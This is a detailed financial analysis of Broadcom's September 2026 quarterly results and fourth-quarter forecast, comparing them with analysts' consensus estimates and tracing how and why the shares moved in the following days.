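# Investor reaction to Broadcom's September 2026 earnings and fourth-quarter guidance

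## Broadcom's AI chip business and how quarterly forecasts are judged

On 2 September 2026 Broadcom, an American company that designs chips and sells business software, reported record quarterly results and forecast revenue of about $34.8 billion for August to October, 93% more than a year earlier. It expected $21.7 billion of that to come from chips for artificial intelligence. Rooprai reported for Reuters that evening that analysts had on average expected total revenue of $35.03 billion, so the forecast fell short by less than 1%. The AI forecast slightly exceeded their estimates. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the shares slipped about 1%, to roughly $360, in extended trading, after the exchange's regular session had closed. They fell several percent more the next morning.

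### What Broadcom sells

Broadcom has two divisions, semiconductors and infrastructure software. Its annual report for fiscal 2025, *Form 10-K*, lists dozens of products under them, from Wi-Fi chips for phones to mainframe software. Sales of AI semiconductors, which include custom AI processors and networking chips for AI data centres, made up 56% of all revenue in the quarter to 2 August 2026, up from about a third a year earlier. The table combines the revenue that Broadcom (2026) reported with the breakdown that chief executive Hock Tan gave analysts on the conference call afterwards, which StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* reproduces in full.

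| Line of business | Main products | Revenue, quarter to 2 August 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom AI processors (XPUs) | Processors such as Google's TPU | about $12.2 billion | 41% |
| AI networking | Switches, lasers and other optical parts | about $4.5 billion | 15% |
| Other semiconductors | Chips for broadband, storage, phones and industry | $4.2 billion | 14% |
| Infrastructure software | VMware, mainframe and security software | $8.8 billion | 30% |

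Tan put XPUs at 73% of AI revenue, and the dollar amounts in the top two rows follow from that share.

XPU is Broadcom's name for a custom AI processor that it designs with one customer. XPUs compete with graphics processing units (GPUs), mainly Nvidia's, which still handle most AI work. Both kinds of chip perform huge numbers of similar calculations at once, which AI developers need for training models and for inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests. Nvidia designs its GPUs itself and sells the same product to many buyers, so each chip has to suit all of them. For example, Nvidia's Rubin GPUs can do both training and inference, while Jalapeño, the chip Broadcom developed with OpenAI, does only inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

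The customer specifies the work that an XPU must do. Broadcom contributes ready-made building blocks, including the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed and the packaging that joins the processor to fast memory. Outside manufacturers, including Taiwan's TSMC, then produce most of the silicon. OpenAI (2026) reported that Jalapeño took nine months to go from design to production, and that in early tests it did substantially more work per watt than the best existing chips. Tan told analysts on the call that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU for the same work. These claims come from companies with a stake in the chips' success.

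The commercial difference between GPUs and XPUs matters more to investors than the technical one. Nvidia can offer a GPU to another buyer if the first turns it down, but an XPU is usually made for a single customer. Broadcom's AI revenue therefore arrives in large blocks from a few companies that plan their purchases years ahead, which lets Broadcom forecast its sales unusually far in advance. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ended 3 May lists $164.6 billion of firm customer commitments across chips and software, including a long-term contract for custom AI processors. The company expected about 30% of that total to become revenue within twelve months.

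The same arrangement leaves Broadcom dependent on the decisions of a few customers. Its five largest end customers already accounted for about 40% of revenue in fiscal 2025, before AI sales rose most steeply. A customer can also give its next design to another supplier. Google is developing a version of its processor with the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, and in August 2026 it signed a custom-chip deal with Marvell, an American rival of Broadcom, although it had agreed in April to a supply contract with Broadcom that runs to 2031.

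Broadcom had six XPU customers in September 2026, one more than Converge Digest reported after the December 2025 results. Tan identified four of them on the call. Google and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are AI labs, companies that develop leading AI models. Google has worked on its tensor processing unit, or TPU, for about ten years, far longer than OpenAI or Meta has worked on a chip of its own. Anthropic uses Google's TPU, and Broadcom delivered the same model, Ironwood, to both Google and Anthropic during the quarter to August.

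Broadcom's networking chips connect the thousands of processors that run a large AI model. These processors must exchange data constantly, and a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. Broadcom sells the switches that direct this traffic within and between racks, and the lasers and signal processors that carry it over optical fibre. Its newest switch in volume production, Tomahawk 6, handles about 100 terabits per second. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the semiconductor division, told analysts that large AI data centres use this switch even where they do not use Broadcom's XPUs. Part of the AI revenue therefore does not depend on whether custom processors win business from GPUs.

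Broadcom's other businesses are growing more slowly. Sales of non-AI chips were level with the previous quarter, as a decline in wireless offset gains in broadband and storage. The software division's best-known product is VMware, which lets a company run many separate virtual computers on its own servers and manage them much as a public cloud provider would. Broadcom expected software revenue to "stabilize" at about $8.7 billion in the coming quarter. Non-AI chips and software still made up nearly two-fifths of the $34.8 billion forecast, so investors who were disappointed by the total were not necessarily disappointed by the AI business.

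### Fiscal quarters and profit measures

Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. The third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended on 2 August, and the fourth runs from 3 August to 1 November 2026. About a third of the fourth quarter had passed when Tan presented the forecast. Broadcom plans to publish the actual figures on 9 December 2026. On the call, Tan also forecast AI revenue for fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028, which begin in November 2026 and November 2027.

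Other companies number their fiscal quarters and years differently. For example, Nvidia's results for May to July 2026 belong to the second quarter of its fiscal 2027, although they cover almost the same weeks as Broadcom's third quarter of fiscal 2026.

Broadcom reports profit in two ways. GAAP profit follows generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules. Non-GAAP profit leaves out certain items, chiefly share-based pay and the amortization of acquired assets, which is the gradual write-down of things like technology and customer contracts from companies Broadcom bought. In the third quarter these two items came to about $2 billion each and accounted for nearly all of the gap between GAAP operating income of $16.0 billion and the non-GAAP figure of $20.1 billion. Leaving out share-based pay matters because, although it takes no cash out of the company, it dilutes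 existing shareholders. Broadcom's margin forecasts and analysts' profit estimates still use the non-GAAP basis, so a comparison between them has to use it too.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the products sold. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administrative costs. On a non-GAAP basis, Broadcom spent about $25 of every $100 of third-quarter revenue on the products and about $7 on those other costs, for a gross margin of 75% and an operating margin of 68%.

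### Guidance, consensus and unpublished expectations

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its revenue or profit for a coming period. For the fourth quarter, Broadcom forecast revenue of about $34.8 billion, AI revenue of about $21.7 billion and an operating margin of about 66%, without giving ranges. It described the guidance as "only an estimate" of what it believed, on the day it was issued, it could achieve, and accepted no duty to update it except as required by law.

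Managers have a reason to set such forecasts low, since a company loses credibility if it misses them and suffers little if it exceeds them. Investors know this, so they expect more than the company predicts. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Tan on the call what might lift the following year's AI revenue above the company's forecast. "Whatever I tell you, you guys go on and bring a bigger number," Tan answered, adding that management tried to be conservative.

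Consensus is the average of the estimates published by analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokers. Data providers collect these estimates from somewhat different groups of analysts and at different times, so there is no single official figure. The $35.03 billion in the Reuters report came from the provider LSEG, while iTiger's *Broadcom's Stunning AI Chip Forecast Dwarfs Short-Term Revenue Miss* gives $35.1 billion. Broadcom's guidance was 0.7% below the first figure and 0.9% below the second. The average also doesn't show how much the estimates vary, and guidance slightly below it may still be higher than many of them.

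Investors may expect a different figure from the analysts' consensus, and they seldom publish it. Traders call this figure a whisper number. It tends to exceed the consensus when a company regularly beats forecasts. Duprey (2026), in *Broadcom's Q3 Beats the Street*, counted the September report as Broadcom's ninth in a row with results above the consensus.

News from a competitor can also raise expectations. According to Kwon (2026), in *'엔비디아 라이벌' 브로드컴, 3분기 매출 40조…4분기 전망은 기대 하회*, Nvidia had lifted expectations for AI chip companies generally a week earlier by forecasting quarterly revenue of $108 billion when analysts expected $104.2 billion. An investor who wanted Broadcom to exceed its own consensus by the same proportion would have looked for about $36.3 billion. Nobody has shown that investors held that number, but it illustrates how much larger the disappointment could have been than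 the published gap of $0.23 billion.

In a similar episode in September 2024, Broadcom forecast revenue of about $14 billion, 0.3% below the consensus of $14.04 billion, and its shares fell nearly 5% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Broadcom forecasts lukewarm quarterly revenue despite AI chip surge, shares fall* (2024). Weak spending on broadband equipment had held the forecast down while orders for AI chips rose sharply. One analyst, Kinngai Chan, called it unreasonable for investors to expect "Nvidia-type results" from Broadcom. The remark implies that some investors did expect such results, regardless of the consensus estimate.

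Share prices respond to the difference between news and expectations because buyers have already paid for what they expect. Suppose a company earned $4 a share last year and analysts forecast an average of $5 for this year. The investors who trade the shares most expect $5.50 and will pay 20 times that profit, so the shares cost $110. The company then announces that it expects to earn $5.20. That is 30% more than last year and 4% more than analysts forecast, but at 20 times profit the shares are worth only $104, so the price falls by about 5%.

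Now suppose the announcement also makes investors less sure about later years, so they will pay only 19 times profit. The price drops to $98.80, a fall of 10%. An outsider can see the $4, the $5, the $5.20 and the price, but cannot observe the $5.50 or the change from 20 to 19. Many other pairs of numbers would produce the same fall.

The second step matters a lot for a company like Broadcom, because most of a fast-growing company's value depends on profits years away. One quarter's revenue contributes very little to that value directly. A shortfall of $0.23 billion can move the price by more than the missing revenue is worth if investors treat it as evidence about later years, or leave the price unchanged if they attribute it to the timing of a few deliveries. On 2 September they also had other evidence to weigh. The call began at 5 p.m. New York time, during extended trading, and over about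 an hour Broadcom's managers forecast AI revenue for two further years, predicted a lower gross margin and took questions about how Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for their chips.

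## The reported results and the fourth-quarter forecast against analysts' estimates

Investors had Broadcom's results and forecast before the call began. The results for the quarter to 2 August were slightly better than analysts had expected, and the forecast for the quarter to 1 November was slightly below the most widely quoted average estimates. AI chips did well in both the results and the forecast. Software and non-AI chips fell short of estimates in the results and probably account for the shortfall in the forecast too.

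### Third-quarter results

News coverage cited two sets of consensus estimates for the third quarter. The Star's *Broadcom forecasts explosive AI chip growth* (2026) gives those compiled by Bloomberg, and The Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip forecast as Big Tech keeps writing bigger checks* (2026) gives the LSEG figures that Reuters uses. The table compares both sets with the results and with the guidance that Broadcom (2026) issued on 3 June. A dash marks a measure with no guidance or no reported consensus.

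| Measure | Year earlier | June guidance | Consensus | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $15.95 billion | $29.4 billion | $29.36 billion (LSEG); about $29.5 billion (Bloomberg) | $29.59 billion |
| AI semiconductor revenue | about $5.2 billion | $16.0 billion | $15.9 billion (Bloomberg) | $16.7 billion |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.69 | – | $3.24 (LSEG); $3.23 (Bloomberg) | $3.32 |
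| Free cash flow | $7.0 billion | – | – | $13.7 billion |

Analysts tend to keep their estimates close to a company's guidance. Both average revenue estimates in the table are within about $0.1 billion of Broadcom's guidance of $29.4 billion, so revenue beat all three figures by less than 1%. AI revenue was a bigger surprise, at 5% above the Bloomberg average, which had been slightly below the company's AI guidance.

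AI revenue exceeded the Bloomberg average by $0.8 billion while total revenue exceeded it by only about $0.1 billion, so the rest of the company must have sold less than analysts expected. INDmoney (2026), an investment platform, puts the software part of Broadcom's June guidance at about $8.9 billion, which leaves $20.5 billion for semiconductors, including $4.5 billion outside AI.

| Line of business | June guidance | Reported | Difference |
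|---|---|---|---|
| AI semiconductors | $16.0 billion | $16.7 billion | +$0.70 billion |
| Other semiconductors | $4.5 billion | $4.14 billion | −$0.36 billion |
| Infrastructure software | $8.9 billion | $8.75 billion | −$0.15 billion |
| Total | $29.4 billion | $29.59 billion | +$0.19 billion |

AI chip sales exceeded estimates by $0.70 billion, but shortfalls in the two other businesses offset $0.51 billion of that, leaving a net surplus of $0.19 billion. The split between AI and other chips is approximate because the figure for other chips comes from subtracting a rounded AI figure from the semiconductor division's $20.84 billion. On the call, Tan gave sales of other chips as $4.2 billion, which would make their shortfall about $0.3 billion and the AI surplus correspondingly smaller. The net surplus would not change.

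Software revenue was only 1.7% below guidance and still grew 29% over the year. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, grew more slowly, at 15%. That was down from 17% in the previous quarter, according to INDmoney, although Tan described the rate as "sustained". Revenue can grow faster than recurring revenue for a while because accounting rules let a company book part of some multi-year licences as soon as the contract starts. Recurring revenue is therefore the better guide to future growth, and it does not suggest another 29% increase.

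Earnings per share beat the consensus by about 2.5%, more than revenue did. Broadcom doesn't forecast quarterly earnings per share, but in June it forecast an operating margin of 67%. On revenue of $29.4 billion, that margin gives operating income of $19.7 billion. After about $0.6 billion of net interest and other items, and tax at 16%, that comes to $3.25 a share on 4.94 billion shares, almost exactly the analysts' figure. Operating income was $20.1 billion. Of the extra seven cents a share, about two came from the additional revenue and five from an operating margin nearly one percentage point higher than forecast.

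Free cash flow, the cash from operations minus spending on plant and equipment, reached a record $13.7 billion. That was a third more than in the previous quarter but $2.7 billion less than non-GAAP net income, partly because customers owed Broadcom $2.9 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start. These unpaid bills grew more slowly than sales, falling from 49% of quarterly revenue to 46%, so the cash figures give no sign that Broadcom achieved the AI surplus by letting customers pay later.

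### What the fourth-quarter forecast contained

The press release gave only total revenue and AI revenue. Tan and the chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, gave the other revenue figures on the call. The year-earlier figures in the table are calculated from the growth rates Broadcom published with the forecast.

| Line of business | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 | Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | Forecast for the fourth quarter | Change from the third quarter |
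|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI semiconductors | about $6.5 billion | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| Other semiconductors | about $4.6 billion | $4.14 billion | $4.3 billion | about +$0.2 billion |
| Infrastructure software | about $7.0 billion | $8.75 billion | $8.7 billion | −$0.05 billion |
| Total | about $18.0 billion | $29.59 billion | $34.8 billion | +$5.2 billion |

The three parts of the forecast add up to $34.7 billion because of rounding. Thuener put all semiconductors at about $26.1 billion, which would make other chips $4.4 billion.

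AI chips accounted for about 96% of the revenue growth expected from the third quarter to the fourth. INDmoney calculated that they supplied 84% of the increase in revenue from the third quarter of fiscal 2025 to the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Software provided most of the rest of that increase, but Broadcom expected it to add nothing to growth in the fourth quarter. Sales of other chips were expected to recover slightly from the third quarter but remain about 5% lower than a year earlier.

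The AI forecast is based on programmes for four customers. According to StatementDog's transcript, Tan expected to speed up deliveries of the Ironwood processor to Anthropic and to increase shipments of its successor, TPU 8i, to Google. OpenAI would continue to receive Jalapeño, and Meta would receive production shipments of MTIA, a processor for running models and making recommendations to users. Tan also expected networking revenue to triple over the year, matching the growth in XPU revenue.

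Broadcom's forecast implies that year-over-year growth in AI chip sales will rise from 221% in the third quarter to 236% in the fourth, and Tan used the word "accelerate" in the press release. But growth from the previous quarter would slow from 54% to 30%, and the dollar increase would shrink from about $5.9 billion to $5.0 billion. The yearly rate is lifted by the comparison with the last quarter of fiscal 2025, when Broadcom sold only about $6.5 billion of AI chips, while the quarterly rate follows the current pace more closely. An investor who expected each quarter to add more sales than the one before could find the forecast disappointing for that reason alone.

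The slowdown may not appear in the actual results. If fourth-quarter AI revenue exceeds Broadcom's forecast by $0.7 billion, as it did in the third quarter, the increase will be $5.7 billion, almost as large as the previous one.

Broadcom's forecasts for operating margin, tax rate and share count imply fourth-quarter earnings of about $3.80 a share, if interest is unchanged. That would be 15% more than in the third quarter, compared with an 18% rise in revenue.

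### How the forecast compared with the consensus

Analysts' published average estimates for fourth-quarter revenue differ enough that whether Broadcom's forecast beat expectations depends on which average is used. LSEG and Bloomberg each have one, and INDmoney, citing press coverage, reports a third from the data provider FactSet.

| Data provider | Consensus for fourth-quarter revenue | Broadcom's forecast compared with it |
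|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | $35.1 billion | $0.30 billion below (0.9%) |
| LSEG | $35.03 billion | $0.23 billion below (0.7%) |
| FactSet | $34.68 billion | $0.12 billion above (0.3%) |

Briefing.com's *Broadcom AI Bonanza Keeps Growing, But AVGO Investors Want More* (2026) likewise describes the revenue forecast as "only modestly above expectations", without saying whose average it used. Reports that Broadcom missed expectations were therefore correct for the two best-known averages but wrong for at least one other. Because the forecast was within 1% of every figure in the table, "roughly matched the consensus" is a safer description.

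Providers can publish different averages because they collect different estimates. Suppose 30 analysts forecast $35.1 billion on average, and three of them forecast $36.3 billion. A provider that doesn't collect those three estimates will publish an average of $34.97 billion. Averages can also differ because some providers update their figures later than others. Some analysts may have raised their estimates in the last week of August, after Nvidia's strong forecast, and a provider that still counted their older figures would have shown a lower average.

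Analysts' estimates could also differ more for the fourth quarter than for the third because Broadcom had given less guidance. It had issued its third-quarter guidance three months before the results, and the Bloomberg and LSEG averages ended up $0.14 billion apart. For the fourth quarter, it had published only a forecast of AI revenue for the whole fiscal year, and the highest and lowest of the three averages were $0.42 billion apart. That difference is larger than the gap between any of the averages and Broadcom's fourth-quarter forecast.

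A gap of $0.23 billion is also small for a company that expected to sell about $0.24 billion of AI chips on an average day in the quarter. One large shipment leaving a day after the quarter closed could reduce the quarter's revenue by as much as the whole shortfall.

Individual estimates varied much more than the averages. The Star reports that some analysts forecast more than $36 billion. Broadcom's forecast was $1.2 billion, or 3%, below $36 billion. The average includes these analysts' estimates, but it may understate how much money their clients had staked on a high figure. The published data don't show the amount.

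### Whether the shortfall lay in AI chips

Broadcom forecast fourth-quarter AI revenue of $21.7 billion, which The Star said "narrowly topped" the average of the estimates Bloomberg collected. The total revenue forecast was $0.3 billion lower than expected, so the shortfall was outside AI.

If analysts expected $35.1 billion in total revenue and just under $21.7 billion from AI chips, they expected at least $13.4 billion from software and other chips together. Broadcom's forecast left $13.1 billion for those businesses, about 2% less. This comparison is approximate because the analysts who estimated total revenue were not necessarily the same ones who estimated AI chip revenue.

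The consensus figure of $13.4 billion probably came from Broadcom's June guidance, which implied exactly that amount for software and other chips in the third quarter ($8.9 billion plus $4.5 billion). An analyst who assumed that these slower-growing businesses would hold that level in the fourth quarter would have arrived at the consensus. But the results released alongside the forecast showed that they brought in only $12.9 billion in the third quarter, and Broadcom forecast a partial recovery. On this reading, the disappointing forecast contained little news because it carried forward a weakness already visible in the third-quarter results.

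The source of the shortfall matters for judging the reaction because investors value the two kinds of revenue differently. A shortfall of $0.3 billion in software and in chips for phones or industry is little evidence that customers were delaying their data centres or choosing other suppliers of AI chips, whereas the same shortfall in AI chips could have raised concerns about both.

The Star reports that some analysts expected AI revenue well above $22 billion. Broadcom's slow-growing businesses could hardly have lifted total revenue above $36 billion by themselves, so most of the difference between estimates above that level and the average was probably AI revenue. Investors who shared those expectations would have been disappointed by the AI forecast, even though it exceeded the average estimate.

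### The AI forecast for fiscal 2026

Broadcom also raised its forecast of AI revenue for the full fiscal year from $56 billion to $58 billion. Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%* reports that Tan gave the earlier figure in June. The new forecast is 186% higher than AI revenue in fiscal 2025.

Part of the $2 billion increase came from sales that Broadcom had already made. Results for the first two quarters were already known in June, so the increase must have come from the third and fourth quarters. Third-quarter AI revenue was $0.7 billion above guidance. The remaining $1.3 billion is the rise in Broadcom's fourth-quarter forecast, which means that the June forecast had implied about $20.4 billion for that quarter.

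That figure could be off by about $1 billion in either direction, because Broadcom rounded both annual totals to the nearest billion. Even so, the top of the range implied by the old forecast, about $21.4 billion, was below the $21.7 billion that Broadcom now predicted. The company had therefore raised its fourth-quarter forecast for AI chips, probably by more than $1 billion.

Before Broadcom's announcement, analysts already expected fourth-quarter AI revenue of just under $21.7 billion on average, although the company's own published numbers pointed to roughly $20.4 billion. They had reason to go higher, because the volume of new orders suggested that the annual forecast was cautious. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* lists AI bookings of more than $30 billion for the second quarter, nearly three times that quarter's AI revenue of $10.8 billion.

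The announcement clearly improved on Broadcom's previous forecast but added almost nothing to the consensus, because analysts had already included the improvement in their estimates.

### When the actual results are due

On 1 December, Broadcom still planned to report its fourth-quarter results on 9 December, after the market closed, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

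Broadcom's fourth-quarter results will allow a fairer comparison with September's consensus than the forecast did, because analysts estimate the revenue a company will eventually report, which usually exceeds cautious guidance. Third-quarter revenue was 0.65% higher than the June guidance. If Broadcom beats its fourth-quarter guidance by the same percentage, revenue will be $35.03 billion, matching the LSEG average estimate that the forecast missed.

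## How the shares moved, and how earlier reports compare

Broadcom's shares closed at $367.24 on 2 September, just before the results came out, and at about $357 the next day, a fall of 2.7%. Between those closes, the price dropped more than 6%, recovered fully, dropped again by nearly 6% and then regained about half of the second loss. News reports gave falls of between 1% and 6%, depending on when the reporter checked the price.

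### From one close to the next

The percentages in the table compare each price with the close on 2 September. Prices marked "about" follow from the reported percentages.

| New York time | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September, 4:00 p.m. (regular close) | $367.24 | – |
| 4:25 p.m. | about $345 or less | more than 6% down |
| During the call, which began at 5:00 p.m. | about $375 | about 2% up |
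| 7:59 p.m. | $364.23 | 0.8% down |
| 3 September, 9:37 a.m. | about $346 | 5.9% down |
| 12:05 p.m. | $352.18 | 4.1% down |
| 4:00 p.m. (regular close) | about $357 | 2.7% down |

The shares first fell after the press release. 东方财富网's *博通美股盘后跌超6% 此前第四财季营收展望不及市场预期* (2026), a one-line Chinese news flash from 4:25 p.m. New York time, reported a drop of more than 6% after the revenue forecast came in below expectations. INDmoney put the first drop at about 3%. Both figures can be right, because the shares were down 3% at one point as they fell and again as they rose.

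中国证券报's *业绩超预期，美股龙头盘后大涨超22%* (2026) reported that the shares turned positive during the conference call but were slightly down again soon after 7 p.m. INDmoney put the gain at about 2% and linked it to the moment Broadcom gave its AI revenue forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028. The timing fits that explanation well, although the call also covered other subjects.

Some commentators treated the recovery as final. At about 8:20 p.m. New York time, 金融界's *美股终结三连阴，博通远期指引震惊市场，Snowflake暴涨22%，AI产业链全线共振，戴尔狂飙15.8%* (2026) concluded that the outlook for later years had completely reversed the market's negative view of the quarterly forecast. Thirteen hours later, the shares were down 5.9%, their largest fall since 14 August, according to 每日经济新闻's *博通股价下跌5.9%，创8月14日以来最大跌幅* (2026).

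The price therefore fell by about 5% between 7:59 p.m. and 9:37 a.m. Investors had the night to study the same press release and call, along with any analyst commentary. Many large funds also trade mainly in regular hours, so the opening was their first practical chance to sell. Either could explain the second fall, and prices alone can't distinguish between them.

Other chip stocks also fell at the open. 每日经济新闻 reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, started the day 2% lower. Broadcom is in the index, but even with a 10% weighting, its fall would explain only about 0.6 percentage points of that drop.

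The shares then climbed for the rest of the day. They were at $352.18 shortly after noon, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026), and closed down 2.7%, according to the Associated Press's *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease* (Veiga, 2026).

Headlines of "down 1%" and "down 6%" were therefore both accurate, since they used the same starting price but were taken at different times. The 1% fall was from late Wednesday evening, after the call, and the 6% fall was from either the first minutes after the release or the first minutes of Thursday's session. Rounding added a little confusion, since CRN reported the 1% fall alongside an evening price of about $360, which is 2% below the close.

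### Extended trading and price discovery

American companies usually publish results outside regular trading hours, which run from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. Investors can still trade electronically until 8 p.m. and again from early the next morning, but far fewer do. With fewer orders waiting, a small trade can move the price sharply.

Suppose that after hours the only buyers want 2,000 Broadcom shares at $365, 2,000 at $360 and 2,000 at $350. Someone who sells 5,000 shares at once fills the first two orders and half of the third. The last trade is at $350, so news sites report a fall of 4.7%, although the sale totaled only $1.8 million. About 25 million Broadcom shares trade in an average regular session, so selling 5,000 then would amount to roughly five seconds of trading and hardly affect the price.

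Price discovery, the process by which trading settles on a new price, can take hours after an earnings report because investors receive the information in stages and disagree about what it is worth. On 2 September, they had the quarterly forecast for at least half an hour before they heard anything about fiscal 2028, so the 6% drop at 4:25 p.m. was a response to only the first part of the news.

These early prices can change considerably, as they did for two other companies. Snowflake, a data software company that reported on the same evening, rose more than 22% in extended trading but closed 16.6% higher the next day. Hewlett Packard Enterprise shares spent much of Thursday below their previous close but finished 5% up.

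The next day's regular close is a better measure of the reaction, since many more investors have traded by then. But it also reflects a full day of unrelated news.

### The fall after allowing for the market

Veiga reported that on 3 September the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose 1.1%, and the Nasdaq composite, which contains more technology companies, rose 1.4%. Bond yields eased, and a Federal Reserve governor, Christopher Waller, made investors less certain that interest rates would go up that month. Meta gained 3%, Microsoft 2.7% and Nvidia 1.8%. Broadcom fell on a day when most large technology companies rose, so its 2.7% fall understates how badly investors received its report.

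An abnormal return corrects for this by subtracting the change that the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Beta measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. A share with a beta of 2, for example, tends to rise or fall twice as much as the market. Researchers estimate beta from past prices. They often add a small constant for the share's average daily drift, which makes almost no difference over a single day.

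The calculation assumes a beta of 1.5 because chip companies' shares usually swing more than the market. That figure is not estimated from Broadcom's own price history, so the table also gives results for betas of 1 and 2. The S&P 500's exact gain was 1.06%.

| Assumed beta | Predicted change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.1% | −3.8% |
| 1.5 | +1.6% | −4.3% |
| 2.0 | +2.1% | −4.8% |

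On any of these assumptions, Broadcom's shares did about four or five percentage points worse than expected from the market's rise. They also did 4.5 points worse than Nvidia's.

The rising market may also explain part of Thursday's recovery. Broadcom's loss narrowed by 3.2 percentage points between 9:37 a.m. and the close. If the S&P 500 made its whole gain in that time, a beta of 1.5 would account for 1.6 points, or half of the recovery.

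Falls of this size are common for Broadcom. StockStory counted 19 days in the previous year on which the shares moved by more than 5%, or about one trading day in 13. On 3 September, the shares closed less than 5% from their previous close. They fell 4.6% on 19 August (Griffin, 2026) and 4.8% on 14 September (Ryder, 2026), though Broadcom published no quarterly results on either day.

Traders had also prepared for a bigger move. INDmoney reported that before the results, options prices implied a move of about 7% by the end of the week. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. A trader who buys one option to buy and one to sell, both at the current share price, profits only if the share rises or falls by more than the two options cost together. If they cost 7% of the share price, traders consider a move of that size quite possible. On Friday 4 September the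 shares closed 2.5% below their level before the report, just over a third of the implied move.

### The loss in market value

Broadcom's market value at the close on 2 September was $1,747.2 billion, according to 中国证券报. Dividing that by the share price gives about 4.76 billion shares, so each $1 fall in the price cut market value by about $4.76 billion. The loss was about $103 billion when the shares were down 5.9%, $72 billion when they were down $15 at midday, and $47 billion at the close. Using the abnormal return of −4.3% instead gives a loss of $75 billion.

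These sums apply the latest price to every share, including the great majority not traded that day. They measure what investors thought the company was worth, and Broadcom itself lost no cash.

Broadcom's revenue forecast was $0.23 billion below the LSEG consensus, and the loss in market value at the close was about 200 times that amount. At Broadcom's forecast operating margin of 66% and a 16% tax rate, the missing revenue would have produced about $0.13 billion of profit, or roughly three cents a share, whereas the shares fell by almost $10.

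Even a permanent shortfall would account for less than a third of the fall in market value at the close. If Broadcom's revenue were $0.23 billion lower in every future quarter, its annual profit would be about $0.5 billion lower. At $367.24, the shares traded at about 28 times yearly non-GAAP profit, calculated as four times the third quarter's. At that multiple, the lost profit would be worth $14 billion.

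The missing revenue can't explain the rest of the loss. Investors may have lowered their expectations for later years. If they cut the profit they expected in every future year by 2.7%, the value of the shares would fall by 2.7%. Broadcom raised its forecast for fiscal 2027 on the call, so this explanation works only if investors had hoped for an even higher forecast or doubted that the company could meet the one it gave.

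They may instead have decided that the same profits had become riskier. A simple formula shows how little the perceived risk would have to change:

value = next year's payout to shareholders ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for holding a share, and it rises with risk. If they demand 10% and expect payouts to grow by 6% a year, the shares are worth 25 times next year's payout. If they demand 10.11%, the shares are worth 24.3 times that payout, or 2.7% less. So an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to explain the whole fall. That increase would have had to come from concerns about Broadcom, because the ten-year US government bond yield, which influences the required return on all shares, fell from 4.79% to 4.77% that day.

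A share price can also fall because some investors buy before a report, hoping for a surprise, and sell when it doesn't come, even if their view of the company's long-term profits hasn't changed. Broadcom's share price in the week before the report gives this explanation some support.

### Nvidia's results and the weeks around the report

Nvidia reported on 26 August. Its revenue for May to July was $96.2 billion, according to Kwon, and its forecast of $108 billion for the following quarter was 3.6% above the consensus. StockStory reported that the figures eased fears that spending on AI infrastructure would slow, and that Micron, Intel and Marvell rose along with Broadcom. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that AI infrastructure construction was "at full steam".

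Broadcom's shares rose 4.5%, from $355.59 to $371.54, the day after Nvidia reported its results, according to Rich (2026) in *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Stock Price Up 4.5%*. That added about $76 billion to Broadcom's market value. Nvidia's results moved Broadcom's closing price more than Broadcom's own results did a week later. The two companies compete, but many customers buy both Nvidia's GPUs and Broadcom's XPUs, so strong demand at Nvidia suggests that those customers are still spending.

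Broadcom's own forecast implied faster growth from one quarter to the next, 18% against Nvidia's 12%, but analysts' estimates already included it.

On 2 September Broadcom's shares were still $11.65 above their level before Nvidia's report. The next day's fall removed about 85% of that gain. The sellers may have been investors who bought Broadcom after Nvidia's report in the hope of a similar surprise, or long-term shareholders reacting to the margin forecast. Nobody outside the brokerages can tell the two groups apart.

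The shares closed at $427.76 on 7 August, according to *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 1.3%* (Wallace, 2026), and had lost 14% by the time of the report, so over this longer period there was no build-up of buying to reverse.

| Date | Share price | Compared with 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | $427.76 | 16.5% higher |
| 26 August | $355.59 | 3.2% lower |
| 2 September | $367.24 | – |
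| 3 September | about $357 | 2.7% lower |
| 4 September | $357.89 | 2.5% lower |
| 8 September, early afternoon | $368.56 | 0.4% higher |
| 11 September | $361.99 | 1.4% lower |
| 14 September | $344.72 | 6.1% lower |
| 30 September | $351.19 | 4.4% lower |
| 30 November | $327.08 | 10.9% lower |

Broadcom's shares recovered their 3 September loss within two trading days. Wallace (2026), in *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Up 3%*, recorded a price of $368.56 on Tuesday 8 September, slightly above the level before the report. Either investors' concerns had eased by then or other news had outweighed them.

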